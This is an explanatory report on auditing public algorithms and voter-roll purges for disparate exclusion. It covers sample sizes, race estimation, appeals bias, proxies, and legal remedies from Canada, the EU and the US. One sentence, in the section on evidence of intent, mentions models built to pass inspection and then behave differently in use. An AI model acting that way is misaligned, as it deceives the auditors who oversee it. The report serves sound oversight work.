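An office can also create a gap between groups by choosing whom to check. The American tax authority does not know taxpayers' race when it chooses which returns to examine. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) nonetheless estimates that it examined Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others. Among people who claimed a tax credit for low earners, the paper attributes much of the gap to a decision to look for overclaimed credits instead of other unpaid tax. Looking for the largest total underpayments would have reduced the Black share of those examined and found more unpaid tax, though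 each examination would have cost more.

At the notice stage, the auditor should separate undeliverable letters from unanswered ones. Of the postcards that Wisconsin sent to suspected movers in 2017, 83,743 came back as undeliverable and 251,959 got no reply, according to Huber and colleagues. The state initially removed both groups of voters, although an undeliverable postcard is better evidence of a move than an unanswered one.

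Some people drop out of a process without leaving a record. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, audited Barcelona's public employment agency, whose staff search a commercial platform for candidates and send shortlists to employers. Men and women did about equally well overall, but for jobs with mid-range salaries, women's chance of reaching a shortlist was 79 percent of men's. The agency had no record of whom the searches left out, so nobody could check whether those people were suitable. The data also included no candidates aged 55 or over. Galdón-Clavell could recognise this as a problem only by comparing the data with the city's labour force, in which that age group made up 15.6 percent.

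That audit used a common American benchmark, which flags a group's success rate if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. The benchmark suits hiring, where most applicants are rejected, but not voter rolls, where nearly everyone stays on. In the invented example, 98.5 percent of group B's eligible voters are on the roll on election day, and 99.8 percent of group A's are. Group B easily passes because its rate is 99 percent of group A's. An auditor of a voter roll should therefore compare exclusion rates instead.

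A wrongful exclusion rate also misses exclusion caused by the eligibility rule itself, because it counts only people who met the rule and were still excluded. An honestly marked literacy test for voters would have had a rate near zero, because the people it excluded were ineligible under the law. The auditor should therefore also report how many people in each group the system excludes, including those who are ineligible under the rule.

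### How many people to investigate

An office with good records can count its flags and removals exactly. But finding out who was eligible means investigating individuals, so the auditor usually needs a random sample. It should come from the roll as it stood before the removals, so that it includes both removed and retained people. The sample size depends on the two wrongful exclusion rates that the auditor wants to tell apart, written here as p₁ and p₂:

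**Eligible people needed per group = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²**

The number 7.85 comes from two conventional choices, a significance level of 5 percent and power of 80 percent. This significance level means that if the groups had equal rates, the test would wrongly show a difference one time in twenty. This power means that if the rates really were p₁ and p₂, the test would detect the difference four times out of five. The corresponding values of the normal distribution are about 1.96 and 0.84, and squaring the sum of the unrounded values gives about 7.85.

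For rates of 1 and 5 percent, the calculation is 7.85 × (0.0099 + 0.0475) ÷ 0.04², or about 280 people per group.

| Rates to tell apart | Eligible people needed per group |
|---|---|
| 1% and 5% | about 280 |
| 1% and 2% | about 2,300 |
| 1% and 1.5% | about 7,750 |

If one in eight registrations is out of date, the auditor has to draw about 320 names to get 280 eligible people. The formula is also rough when few exclusions are expected, and a sample of 280 with a 1 percent exclusion rate would contain only about three. A standard correction raises the required number of eligible people from 280 to about 330.

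Small differences in exclusion rates are the hardest to detect because the sample-size formula divides by the square of the difference. Shrinking the gap from four percentage points to half a point would multiply the required sample by 64 if nothing else changed. But outcomes vary less when exclusion rates are lower, so the actual increase would be about 27 times. In the hypothetical district of 200,000 voters described earlier, wrongly excluding 1.5 percent of party B's supporters and 1 percent of party A's would shift the margin by about 330 votes in A's favor. That could decide only a very close race, but detecting it reliably would take more than 15,000 investigations.

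The auditor can save work by sampling removed and retained people separately. Suppose an office removed 2,500 of a group's 50,000 voters. If 20 percent of a sample of the removed people were eligible, the office wrongly excluded about 500 people. If 95 percent of a sample of the retained people were eligible, about 45,125 of the 47,500 people still on the roll were eligible. The wrongful exclusion rate is the 500 people wrongly removed divided by the estimated 45,625 eligible people in the group, or 1.1 percent. The auditor can also use the second sample to estimate how many ineligible people the office missed.

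Pooling several audits can reveal a difference in exclusion rates that is too small for each audit to detect alone. Suppose an auditor investigates 2,000 eligible people per group at each of four elections, and the true exclusion rates are 1 and 1.5 percent. Each audit has only about a 30 percent chance of finding a significant difference, so in most of them the office would appear to treat the groups equally. Pooling all four gives 8,000 people per group and raises the chance to about 81 percent.

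Pooling data makes sense only if the rule and its effects stayed much the same over the period. In Barcelona, the gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates fell from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, so the average describes neither year well. Auditors should also decide in advance when they will test the pooled data. If they test at the 5 percent level after every election until they get a significant result, their chance of a false alarm will be higher than 5 percent.

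### When party or race is missing

Many voter files do not record party, and the gaps can be worst for the people an audit most needs to study. In June 2024, Ohio published a list of 158,857 registrations it planned to remove. *Measuring Mistakes* (Sweeney and Visnaw, 2025) found that 71 percent of all registrations in the state had no recorded party, and that none of those on the removal list had one. Ohio assigns a party to people who voted in a primary in the past two years, but the state said the registrations on the list had been inactive or out of date for at least four years. An auditor might find more party records in an older copy of the roll.

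Race is easier to study in a few places. The voter files of six Southern states include the race that most voters reported, according to *Race and ethnicity data for first, middle, and surnames*, though the entry is missing for 9.3 percent of voters in Georgia. Elsewhere, researchers usually estimate race from names and addresses with a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). For each group, it multiplies two numbers:

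**Relative chance of belonging to a group = how common the surname is in that group × the group's share of the neighbourhood**

Dividing each group's result by the total for all groups gives the probability that a person belongs to that group. Suppose a surname is five times as common in a minority as in the majority. A resident with that surname has a 56 percent chance of belonging to the minority if it makes up 20 percent of the neighbourhood, and a 21 percent chance if it makes up 5 percent.

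An auditor who assigned everyone to their most likely group would count everyone with that surname in the second neighbourhood as a member of the majority, and would be wrong about a fifth of them. *STRATA* (2025) describes research in which BISG often made this kind of mistake, classifying members of minorities in affluent areas as white. The paper reports an overall error rate of 15.1 percent for the method among Florida voters.

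These mistakes can hide a real gap. Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai (2026), in *ℓBISG*, prove that assigning people to their likeliest group shrinks the measured gap, provided that people of the same group and area face the same risk whatever their name:

**Measured gap = true gap × (1 − share of the assigned majority who are really minority − share of the assigned minority who are really majority)**

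Suppose the true rates are 1 percent for the majority and 5 percent for the minority. If 15 percent of the people assigned to the majority and 25 percent of those assigned to the minority actually belong to the other group, the measured rates are 1.6 and 4 percent. The gap falls from 4 percentage points to 2.4, so the auditor needs about 740 people per group instead of 280.

Estimates of a group's racial makeup can be more accurate when an audit averages people's race probabilities instead of assigning each person to one race. Chasalow and colleagues overstated the white share of Florida's electorate by 5.8 percentage points when they assigned each voter to one race, but understated it by only 1.4 points when they averaged the probabilities.

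Voter-roll checks are especially hard to audit because the software compares names. Among members of one minority in one town, those with the most distinctive names may be both the most likely to be flagged and the easiest for the auditor to identify as members, which could make the measured gap too large. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (2018) shows more generally that assigning people to groups by a probability cut-off can overstate or understate a disparity.

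Weighting people by their probabilities does not always solve this. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023) finds that the standard estimate is biased when outcomes still differ by race among people with the same surname, location and other recorded characteristics. That might not happen with a flag that depended only on spelling, but it would if a hearing officer treated people differently by race.

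Averages for an area can mislead even more. Suppose 40 percent of the eligible voters in a neighbourhood belong to a minority, and the office wrongly excludes 3 percent of all eligible voters there. The minority's wrongful exclusion rate could be anything from zero, if everyone wrongly excluded belonged to the majority, to 7.5 percent, if they all belonged to the minority. An auditor faces the same problem when using a precinct's election results to guess the party of the people removed from its roll.

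Sometimes the safest way to report a disparity is as a range. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2019) provides methods for calculating the narrowest range that the data allow without strong assumptions. A similar range is the estimate that Black taxpayers were examined at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others. The whole range is above 1, so Black taxpayers faced a higher rate even though the size of the disparity is uncertain.

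BISG needs tables of how common each name is in each group, which few countries publish. Chasalow and colleagues propose a method that needs only a list of typical names for each group, which a language model can write. They tested it by estimating the religious sect of people on Lebanon's voter registry. This could make audits possible in many more countries, but a government could use the same method to find members of a group it wanted to exclude.

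### Why successful appeals are a biased sample

Counting successful appeals can mislead an auditor about which groups were wrongly excluded most often, even though an official body has confirmed each mistake. The people who appeal are usually those who received the notice, understood it, and had the time and documents to respond. Suppose an office wrongly excludes 1,000 people from each of two groups, and 60 percent of the first group appeal but only 15 percent of the second. If 90 percent of the appeals in each group succeed, the first group wins 540 and the second 135. An auditor who counted successful appeals would conclude that the first group suffered four times as many errors. The share of appeals that succeed, such as the 91 percent in West Bengal, is also a poor estimate of the share of people who were wrongly excluded among those who did not appeal.

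Counting the people who re-register has a similar weakness. Sweeney and Visnaw looked for people on Ohio's removal list who were on the roll under the same name and address just before the November 2024 election. They found 1,761, or 2,395 when they allowed for small differences in the address. That is 1 to 1.5 percent of the list. These counts are minimums because they leave out eligible people who did not re-register.

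Voters born in the 1950s or earlier were over-represented among those who returned. Sweeney and Visnaw take this as a sign that the errors fell more heavily on older people, but older people may have been better at noticing and correcting them. The same doubt applies to Trumbull County, where 6.3 percent of the people on the list returned.

In Wisconsin, a person wrongly flagged as having moved could be identified only if they voted, so errors would have seemed more common in groups with higher turnout. To account for this, Huber and colleagues repeated their comparison using only the suspected movers who had voted. More than 21 percent of the Black voters and 17 percent of the Hispanic voters had used the address flagged as out of date, compared with about 10 percent of the white voters. Differences in turnout therefore did not explain the gap.

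A better approach is to visit a random sample of everyone removed, including those who never appealed. The auditor should also report how many people in the sample could not be found, since they may differ from those who were.

### Proxies and masking

*Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (Barocas and Selbst, 2015), given to the American agency that enforces employment discrimination law, describes several ways a system can discriminate without anyone intending it. The designers may choose a goal that disadvantages one group, or train the system on past decisions that were prejudiced. The data may describe some groups in too little detail to judge them accurately. A criterion may be a useful predictor but also a proxy for race or sex. *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2016) develops the legal argument.

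The Dutch system for checking student grants was very simple but contained strong proxies. From 2012 to 2023, the education agency scored students on the risk that they had falsely claimed to live away from their parents, using only their type of education, age and distance from their parents' address. In *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) used software to sort the students of 2014 into three clusters by these characteristics, without data on their origins. They then used national statistics to estimate how many students in each cluster had a non-European migration background.

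| Cluster | Rated high risk | Estimated non-European migration background |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest scores | 3% | 10% |
| Middle | 19% | 17% |
| Highest scores | 50% | 41% |

The clustering method lets an auditor look for unequal treatment when nobody has recorded race or origin. But it grouped students by the same facts the agency had used to score them, so it was almost certain to find clusters with different scores. The link between the scores and migration background came from the national statistics. The audit also measured how often students were flagged, not how often they were flagged wrongly, because officials had investigated only 3,179 of the 298,882 students in the two years it covered. The Dutch government apologised for indirect discrimination in 2024 and announced €61 million in compensation.

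Masking is deliberate discrimination hidden behind data choices that look neutral. For example, an official could search the data for a permitted criterion that reliably picks out a group, then add it to the rule for that reason. Barocas and Selbst accept that this is technically possible but consider unintended discrimination more pressing. They argue that employment discrimination is already so hard to prove that a prejudiced employer would gain little from an elaborate disguise.

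Their argument is less reassuring about governments, because a governing party has more reason to disguise a rule's purpose. It may have to defend the rule in court and in the press, and the rule could help it win an election. Mississippi's constitutional convention of 1890 chose voting criteria in much this way.

An unintended proxy and a masked one may produce identical results, but an auditor can still test whether a suspicious criterion is useful by running the check without it. Suppose a rule flags 1,000 people, 50 of them ineligible. Without its spelling criterion, it flags 600 people, 48 of them ineligible. The criterion therefore adds 400 flags but catches only two more ineligible people. If 300 of those 400 flags fall on a group that makes up a fifth of the roll, the office should have to explain why it needs the criterion.

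Removing the criterion may not be enough if the system learns from data. Prince and Schwarcz warn in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* that AI systems without access to the obvious proxies will use less obvious ones. The auditor therefore has to measure the results again after the change.

### Evidence of intent

Statistics on outcomes cannot show why someone chose a rule. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, explain that a disparity can come from the rule, its goal, its data or real differences between groups. They argue that algorithms could make discrimination easier to prove, because an investigator can rerun software with one fact changed, which is impossible with a human decision, and can look up the exact goal its designers set. This works only if the law makes organisations keep the data and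 the software. Otherwise, they warn, discrimination could become harder to detect than it is now.

Records of rejected alternatives can be especially informative. In a hypothetical example from Kleinberg and colleagues, a company hires the people whom an algorithm expects to sell the most in their first year, which disadvantages women. Predicting sales over two years would remove the disadvantage and hardly affect total sales, so the company would struggle to justify its choice. If its files showed that it had tested and rejected the two-year version, an investigator could ask who made that decision and what reason they gave.

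Each kind of record can point towards intent, but each can also have an innocent explanation:

| Record | Suspicious finding | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Dated versions of the rule | Stricter matching only in opposition areas | Known errors in those areas' data |
| Timing of changes | A new criterion soon after a bad opinion poll | A fixed date in the election calendar |
| Rejected alternatives | A fairer option that worked equally well | Higher cost or a late delivery |
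| Internal forecasts | An estimate of how many votes each party would lose | A check for possible discrimination |

Several pieces of evidence together are more persuasive than any one alone. If officials estimated the partisan effect, rejected a fairer option that cost no more, and tightened the rule shortly before an election, coincidence is a weak explanation for the unequal exclusion.

These records may not exist, or the office may not have them. In Barcelona, nobody documented the keywords that staff used to search for candidates, and the platform's supplier did not disclose its matching method to the agency. An auditor cannot rule out a bad motive when records are missing, though their absence does not prove one. Officials may also withhold the records they have, so the auditor may need legal powers to obtain them.

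Besides testing a copy of the software, an auditor needs a random sample of the decisions that the office actually issued, with a record of which version of the software made each one. Research has shown that developers can make some models pass inspection and then behave differently in use.

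## Audit rules and legal remedies for public decision systems

An auditor often needs a government's permission to see its records, and the same government may choose the auditor. This is a serious problem when the people in power benefit from an agency's mistakes, though it matters little when the agency wants to find them. Lawyers and computer scientists have proposed audit rules for public decision systems since the 2000s, and several governments have adopted some of them. Most of these rules were proposed with careless agencies in mind, so they may not work when the government that runs a system also appoints its auditor.

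### Technological due process

American agencies traditionally make general rules after inviting public comment, and decide individual cases after giving notice and a chance to be heard. In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the legal scholar Danielle Citron argued that software does both jobs at once without either protection. A programmer who translates a benefits rule into code can change the rule without public debate. Colorado's benefits software included a question for food stamp applicants about whether they were beggars, and it seems to have imposed illegal income and asset limits on Medicaid patients with breast cancer.

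Officials who hear appeals tend to assume that the computer is right. Citron would make them explain in writing how much they relied on it, because research suggests that people who must do this defer to the computer less often.

Citron also wanted courts to consider the cost of expert testimony across everyone affected by a software error. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), American courts weigh the cost of an extra safeguard against its likely benefit, and an expert witness on software usually costs more than one person's claim is worth. If an expert charges $50,000 and the claimant stands to recover $3,000, the expense is hard to justify for that claim alone, but it comes to $10 per person if the same bug has affected 5,000 people.

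Citron proposed catching such bugs earlier by having suppliers publish their source code and agencies run a standard set of tests. Independent policy experts would write invented cases with known answers, such as a cancer patient whose savings should not affect her eligibility. The agency would run these cases before launch and again after every policy change. It might have to keep the cases secret so that a supplier could not program the software to pass only those. A review board would let the public comment on the design.

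A board loyal to the government would ruin many of these safeguards, because it could leave out test cases that might embarrass the government. The Denver welfare board that Citron gives as an example of public participation included mayoral appointees. Publishing the code would still help. In West Bengal, for example, journalists would have been able to see the software's limits on age and family size. But Citron accepts that security systems such as the American "No Fly" list might stay secret, and a government could apply that exception too broadly.

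### Committing to a rule in advance

Published code does not show that an office actually used it. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017), in *Accountable Algorithms*, proposed a way to prove this, even for a rule that has to stay secret for a time. The office writes the rule as a computer file, adds a long random key, and puts both through a hash function, a calculation that turns any file into a short code:

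**Commitment = hash(rule file + secret key)**

The office calculates a code from a secret key and the file containing its decision rule, and publishes the code, for example in a newspaper, before it sees any applications. Nobody can work out the rule from the code, and the office cannot in practice find a different rule that produces the same code. If a court later orders the office to hand over the file and the key, anyone can repeat the calculation and see whether the rule has changed. Kroll and colleagues compare this commitment to a document in a sealed envelope.

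The office can also prove that it applied the rule to a particular person without revealing the rule. It makes separate cryptographic commitments to the rule, the person's data and the decision. It then publishes a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that the committed rule, applied to the committed data, gives the committed decision. The proof reveals nothing else about any of the three. If every decision refers to the same commitment to the rule, the office has used one rule for everybody.

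This method needs no trusted auditor, because any citizen with the right software can check the proof. It would work against officials who secretly make exceptions. In Henan, for example, officials could not have produced a valid proof that the ordinary health rule had turned the bank depositors' codes red.

Proof that an agency applied a rule consistently offers much less protection against a bad rule or false data than against inconsistent decisions. The proof would be just as valid if the rule were a poll tax, or if the agency's records listed a living immigrant as dead. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that consistent application does not make a rule good policy. Kim (2017) adds in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* that bias often comes from society and not from the code, so technical tools alone cannot prevent discriminatory results.

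An office could also commit to a meaningless file, or refuse to reveal the file it committed to. Kroll and colleagues suggest that a court could then punish the office and assume that the file's contents would have counted against it. This remedy requires a court that the government does not control.

### Canada's impact levels

Canada's federal rules on automated decisions took effect in April 2019, according to GCWiki's *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making*, and they cover software that supports a decision as well as software that makes one. They would therefore apply to many systems that only flag people. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires a department to complete an impact assessment and publish the results before a system goes into use, and to update the assessment when the system's functions change.

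The assessment is a questionnaire. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* explains how the answers produce a percentage score, which places the system at one of four levels. The score depends on factors such as how a decision affects people's rights and economic interests, how long it lasts and whether it can be reversed. Higher levels require stricter safeguards. In a draft guide, *How should I implement an Automated Decision System?*, a level I system needs no special approval, levels II and III need approval from a government technology board, and level IV also needs specific authority from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers.

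A department that wanted to avoid scrutiny could answer its own questionnaire optimistically and choose from a wide range of reviewers. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* lists government officials and outside vendors as well as academics and civil-society researchers. Ministers give final approval for the riskiest systems, so the arrangement offers little protection against ministers themselves. It does leave a dated public record of the department's claims, which a court or a later government could compare with the results.

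### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair fraud model

Amsterdam went further than most governments in testing a system for bias. It wanted a model called Smart Check to do the caseworkers' job of choosing which welfare applications to investigate. The city aimed to investigate fewer people, find a larger share of incorrect applications among them, and avoid bias. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes how the investigative newsroom obtained the code and spent eight months testing the model.

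The model scored each application on 15 facts, such as income, assets and housing. These did not include gender or ethnic background, though the designers knew that some could act as proxies for them. The model sent any application that scored above 0.56 to an investigator, who could demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. The city had trained it on past investigations, so it could also have learned the investigators' prejudices.

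Whether the first version was fair depended on the measure:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share flagged among those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three measures show a heavier burden on non-Dutch applicants. By the fourth, the model was harder on Dutch applicants, because a flag against one of them was more likely to be a mistake. The measures are connected by a formula:

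**Share of blameless applicants flagged = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [e ÷ (1 − e)] × d**

Here p is the share of a group that needs investigation, e is the share of flags that are wrong, and d is the share of people needing investigation whom the model flags. The table implies that p was about 47 percent for Dutch applicants and 60 percent for others. If p differs between two groups but e and d are the same, the model must flag different shares of the people in each group who don't need investigation, unless none of its flags are wrong. An auditor who could choose the measure afterwards could therefore often find one that made the system look fair.

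Amsterdam chose in advance to equalise the second measure because needless investigations do harm. It retrained the model, giving more weight to past cases in which Western applicants had needed investigation and non-Western applicants had not. Retraining removed most of the gap by nationality on the city's earlier test data.

In 2023 the city tried the corrected model on real applications for about three months, and the bias reappeared in the opposite direction. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22 percent more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also led to more investigations, but the share that found a problem barely changed. In late November the city announced it was shelving the project.

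Part of the failure probably came from a threshold that was too low, which the city could have raised. More than half of the training cases had needed investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 percent of people on benefits. The reversal of the bias was harder to explain. Amsterdam had followed accepted best practice and spent a lot of time and money, according to an article that the Rainforest Journalism Fund republished.

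Although Amsterdam was testing its own system, the results led the city to stop using it. But its officials wanted to know whether the model was fair. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and the French social security agency confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias.

Privacy law prevented Amsterdam from giving the journalists individual records, so the journalists designed tests, and the city ran them on the real data and returned only totals for each group. This could be a useful model for other audits, but the journalists had to trust the totals, which a dishonest agency could invent. The city also could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results. If an agency committed to a fixed version of its data before the auditor chose the tests, it at least could not alter the records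 to suit them.

### Public registers

The Dutch Algorithm Register, a public register of government algorithms, lists Smart Check under the title *Researchworthiness*. The entry gives the model's purpose, data and stages of human review, and marks it as out of use. But as of its last update in September 2025, almost two years after the city shelved the project, the entry still described the model as more accurate than staff and fairer on almost all sensitive characteristics. It contained no results from the pilot, which had contradicted both claims.

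Amsterdam gave the real results to journalists, so nothing suggests that it meant to mislead anyone. The entry shows how easily an agency's hopes can remain in a register after the evidence has changed. If the government also controls the register, perhaps nobody will have a reason to correct it.

Britain has a similar scheme, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, which gives public bodies a common form for describing a tool, its data and the person responsible for it. In 2024 the government made it compulsory for central departments through policy rather than statute, so a later government could drop it without Parliament's approval. Outsiders cannot calculate a wrongful exclusion rate from either kind of register. The registers are mainly useful for helping journalists, lawyers and researchers find out which systems exist, so that they know what to ask for.

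### Outside auditors with guaranteed access

In *Outsider Oversight* (2022), Raji, Xu and colleagues argue that an audit's value depends on who chooses the auditor, who pays, what the auditor can see and what happens afterwards. If the audited organisation controls all of these, they write, a supposedly independent audit may be no different from an internal one.

This evidence on how to choose and pay auditors comes from other fields. A two-year randomised trial found that environmental auditors were more accurate when a central fund paid them than when the audited firm did. Car owners who can choose their inspector tend to choose a lenient one. A study of nearly 17,000 supplier audits found that inspectors were more lenient with firms they had inspected before. The evidence for rotating auditors is mixed, because a new auditor brings a fresh perspective but knows less about the organisation.

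A government that chooses its own auditor can corrupt an audit even if almost all auditors are honest. Suppose one auditor in ten would overlook a biased rule. If the government picked at random, it would get such an auditor 10 percent of the time, but if it knew the auditors' reputations, it could pick one every time.

Raji and colleagues propose that a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditors, or that a central fund pay them, under the supervision of an oversight board. They designed this mainly for audits of companies. When the government itself is audited, it can still influence the choice of auditor if it appoints the regulator or board. The law would have to give the choice to someone else, such as the opposition parties or a court, or require that auditors be drawn by lot from a list that the government did not write.

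Another solution is to give any qualified researcher access to these systems. A government that can appoint a friendly auditor would find it harder to silence a dozen universities. Outsiders can also notice what official examiners miss. For years the National Institute of Standards and Technology tested facial recognition without measuring differences by race. After outside researchers drew attention to this, a federal test found that Asian and African American people were up to 100 times as likely as white men to be misidentified. But outsiders often lack legal protection. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter to New York University researchers who were studying how it delivered advertisements.

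### The European Union's rules

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 classes AI as high-risk when a public authority uses it to judge who is eligible for essential benefits and services, or to reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The system's provider must manage risks, check the data for bias, keep logs and allow for human oversight. The authority must assess the system's effect on fundamental rights and tell people that it is using AI in decisions about them.

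These duties have not yet begun. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| High-risk benefits system | When the duties apply |
|---|---|
| In use from 2 December 2027 onwards | From the start |
| Already in use, then significantly redesigned | From the redesign |
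| Already in use by a public authority and unchanged | By 2 August 2030 |

An agency that launches a benefits system in November 2027 and does not change its design can therefore wait almost three years to comply. The delay does not affect the Act's ban on certain uses of AI, which has applied since February 2025. The ban covers some forms of social scoring, such as using AI to rate people's behaviour and then treating them badly in an unrelated context. It could apply to an AI system that cut a family's benefits because of a political petition.

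The Act's high-risk duties probably do not cover voter-roll checks. They apply to AI "intended to be used for influencing the outcome of an election", as the law firm Mishcon de Reya quotes the Act, and to AI intended to influence how people vote. The explanatory text on the European Commission's *Recital 62* page exempts tools whose output people do not see directly, such as software for organising a campaign. An election office would describe its software as a way to keep the roll accurate. A government that secretly wanted to remove its opponents would say the same, so a test based on declared purpose is least reliable in the most dangerous case.

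The Commission's draft guidance does not seem to close this gap. European Partnership for Democracy's *Guidelines on High Risk Ai systems* (2026) welcomes the draft's scope, which is broader than the organisation had expected, but the election category still covers only systems intended to influence voters. The Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

The Act's definition of AI creates another gap, because its explanatory text excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. West Bengal's discrepancy checks, Florida's felon list and Robodebt's averaging all worked this way, so a similar system in Europe might not count as AI, even if it excluded many people.

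Under the European Union's AI Act, providers of most high-risk systems, including those for benefits, check their own compliance. An agency that built its own benefits model would therefore assess itself. According to the regulation amending the Act, biometric systems are the only listed high-risk use that currently involves an outside assessment body. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) argues that the Act does not create a real system of audits, and that researchers and civil-society groups need a formal role in one.

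National bodies that protect fundamental rights can demand a system's documentation. Under the amended text, they request it from a market surveillance authority, which must answer without undue delay and can obtain the documents from the agency. The Act requires that authority to be independent, but the national government designates it. If the authority stalls, the rights bodies can still use any separate powers they have under national law.

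The amending regulation also makes some audits easier. European privacy law restricts the use of data on political opinions and ethnic origin, which an auditor may need to measure bias. Agencies may now process such data to find and correct bias, including in tools that decide who gets a permit or licence, if other data would not work. They must delete the data afterwards. But the regulation does not require them to look for bias in such tools, and it bars them from sharing the data. An outside auditor might therefore have to send the agency tests to run, as the journalists did in Amsterdam.

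### Federal and state rules in the United States

The president's budget office sets most of the American federal rules for government AI. In April 2025, its memorandum M-25-21 gave federal agencies a year to introduce safeguards for "high-impact" AI, which includes systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions about people's rights or access to government services. Agencies must test these systems before use, assess their effects, monitor them and offer a way to appeal. The memorandum replaced a 2024 version that had also required agencies to look for and reduce algorithmic discrimination.

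An agency's own chief AI officer can waive these safeguards, and a president can withdraw the memorandum. The memorandum binds only federal agencies, so it does not govern what a county does with a flag from SAVE.

State laws vary widely, but in both Connecticut and Texas the main judgement belongs to an official who may have a stake in the outcome. Connecticut's 2023 law requires a public inventory of the AI systems that state agencies use, and forbids an agency to introduce one if the agency's head determines that it would cause unlawful discrimination or disparate impact. A Texas law, in force since January 2026, prohibits AI designed with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, but specifies that disparate impact alone does not prove intent. Only the state's attorney general, an elected party politician, can enforce it.

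### Comparing the remedies

Some remedies depend on an auditor's judgement, while others take effect on a date or at a stage in the process.

| Remedy | Main cost or objection | If the government appoints the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing rules and results | Can expose personal data and help cheats | Still helps if outsiders get the underlying figures |
| Independent access | Privacy risks and staff time | Works only if the law decides who gets access |
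| Advance approval | Delays useful changes too | Fails unless another authority gives the approval |
| Freeze before elections | Ineligible people stay on the roll | Works, because anyone can check the date |
| Enrolment until a final decision | Ineligible people may vote or receive money | Works unless officials rush the decision |
| Automatic restoration | Ineligible people return as well | Works if a deadline triggers it |

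Publishing names can hurt the people it is meant to protect. In Bihar, a published list of missing names helped voters correct mistakes, but in Venezuela, managers used a searchable list to punish people who had signed a petition. An election office could reduce this risk by publishing only totals for each area, rule and stage of the process, and letting individuals look up their own status privately.

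Independent access is most secure when a law grants it before anyone has something to hide, as Wisconsin's law on poll books did.

Advance approval, or preclearance, worked under the Voting Rights Act because the federal government was judging states and counties. Georgia, for example, had to improve its matching programme to obtain it. But a federal government that approved its own citizenship check would be judging itself. A partisan approver could also block a reform that helped eligible people get onto the voter roll.

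An election freeze, such as the American 90-day rule, needs no judgement about fairness, but a government can still remove people the day before the freeze begins. It should therefore stop only removals, so that officials can still restore people, and last long enough for appeals to finish. At the pace of West Bengal's tribunals, a 90-day freeze would have left time for only 50,000 to 60,000 decisions.

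Keeping people enrolled until a final decision makes the agency bear the consequences of delay. If Texas had waited for officials to check the evidence before removing anyone SAVE flagged, at most 2,146 ineligible people would have stayed on a roll of more than 18 million voters, or about one in 8,400. When more voters are in doubt, polling places can set their ballots aside to be counted once officials confirm the voters' eligibility. But this delays the result, and officials who already know the margin may be tempted to let it influence how they decide the remaining cases.

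In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the U.S. Supreme Court required agencies to offer a hearing before they stop someone's welfare payments. As a result, an agency may pay an ineligible person for months and never recover the money. But if payments stopped before the hearing, an eligible person might be unable to buy food or pay rent while waiting for it.

Automatic restoration would return people to the roll if the agency had not proved them ineligible by a set date. In the earlier example of accumulating exclusions, raising the restoration rate from 50 to 90 percent would make total exclusions level off at about 0.33 percent of the roll instead of 0.6 percent. Automatic restoration would therefore do the most to stop small exclusions from building up enough to entrench power.

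A law could instead restore everyone in a batch of removals if an audit found too many errors. Suppose an office removed 10,000 people and a random sample showed that 15 percent were eligible. Restoring the whole batch would help about 1,500 eligible people but also return about 8,500 ineligible ones, many probably dead or living elsewhere. The rule would fail if the government chose an auditor who reported few errors.

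A deadline avoids that problem, but officials who would otherwise have to restore thousands of people could confirm the removals without reading the files. The law would have to require specific evidence for each removal and treat any removal without it as invalid. Voters would then need a court willing to enforce the rule before the election.
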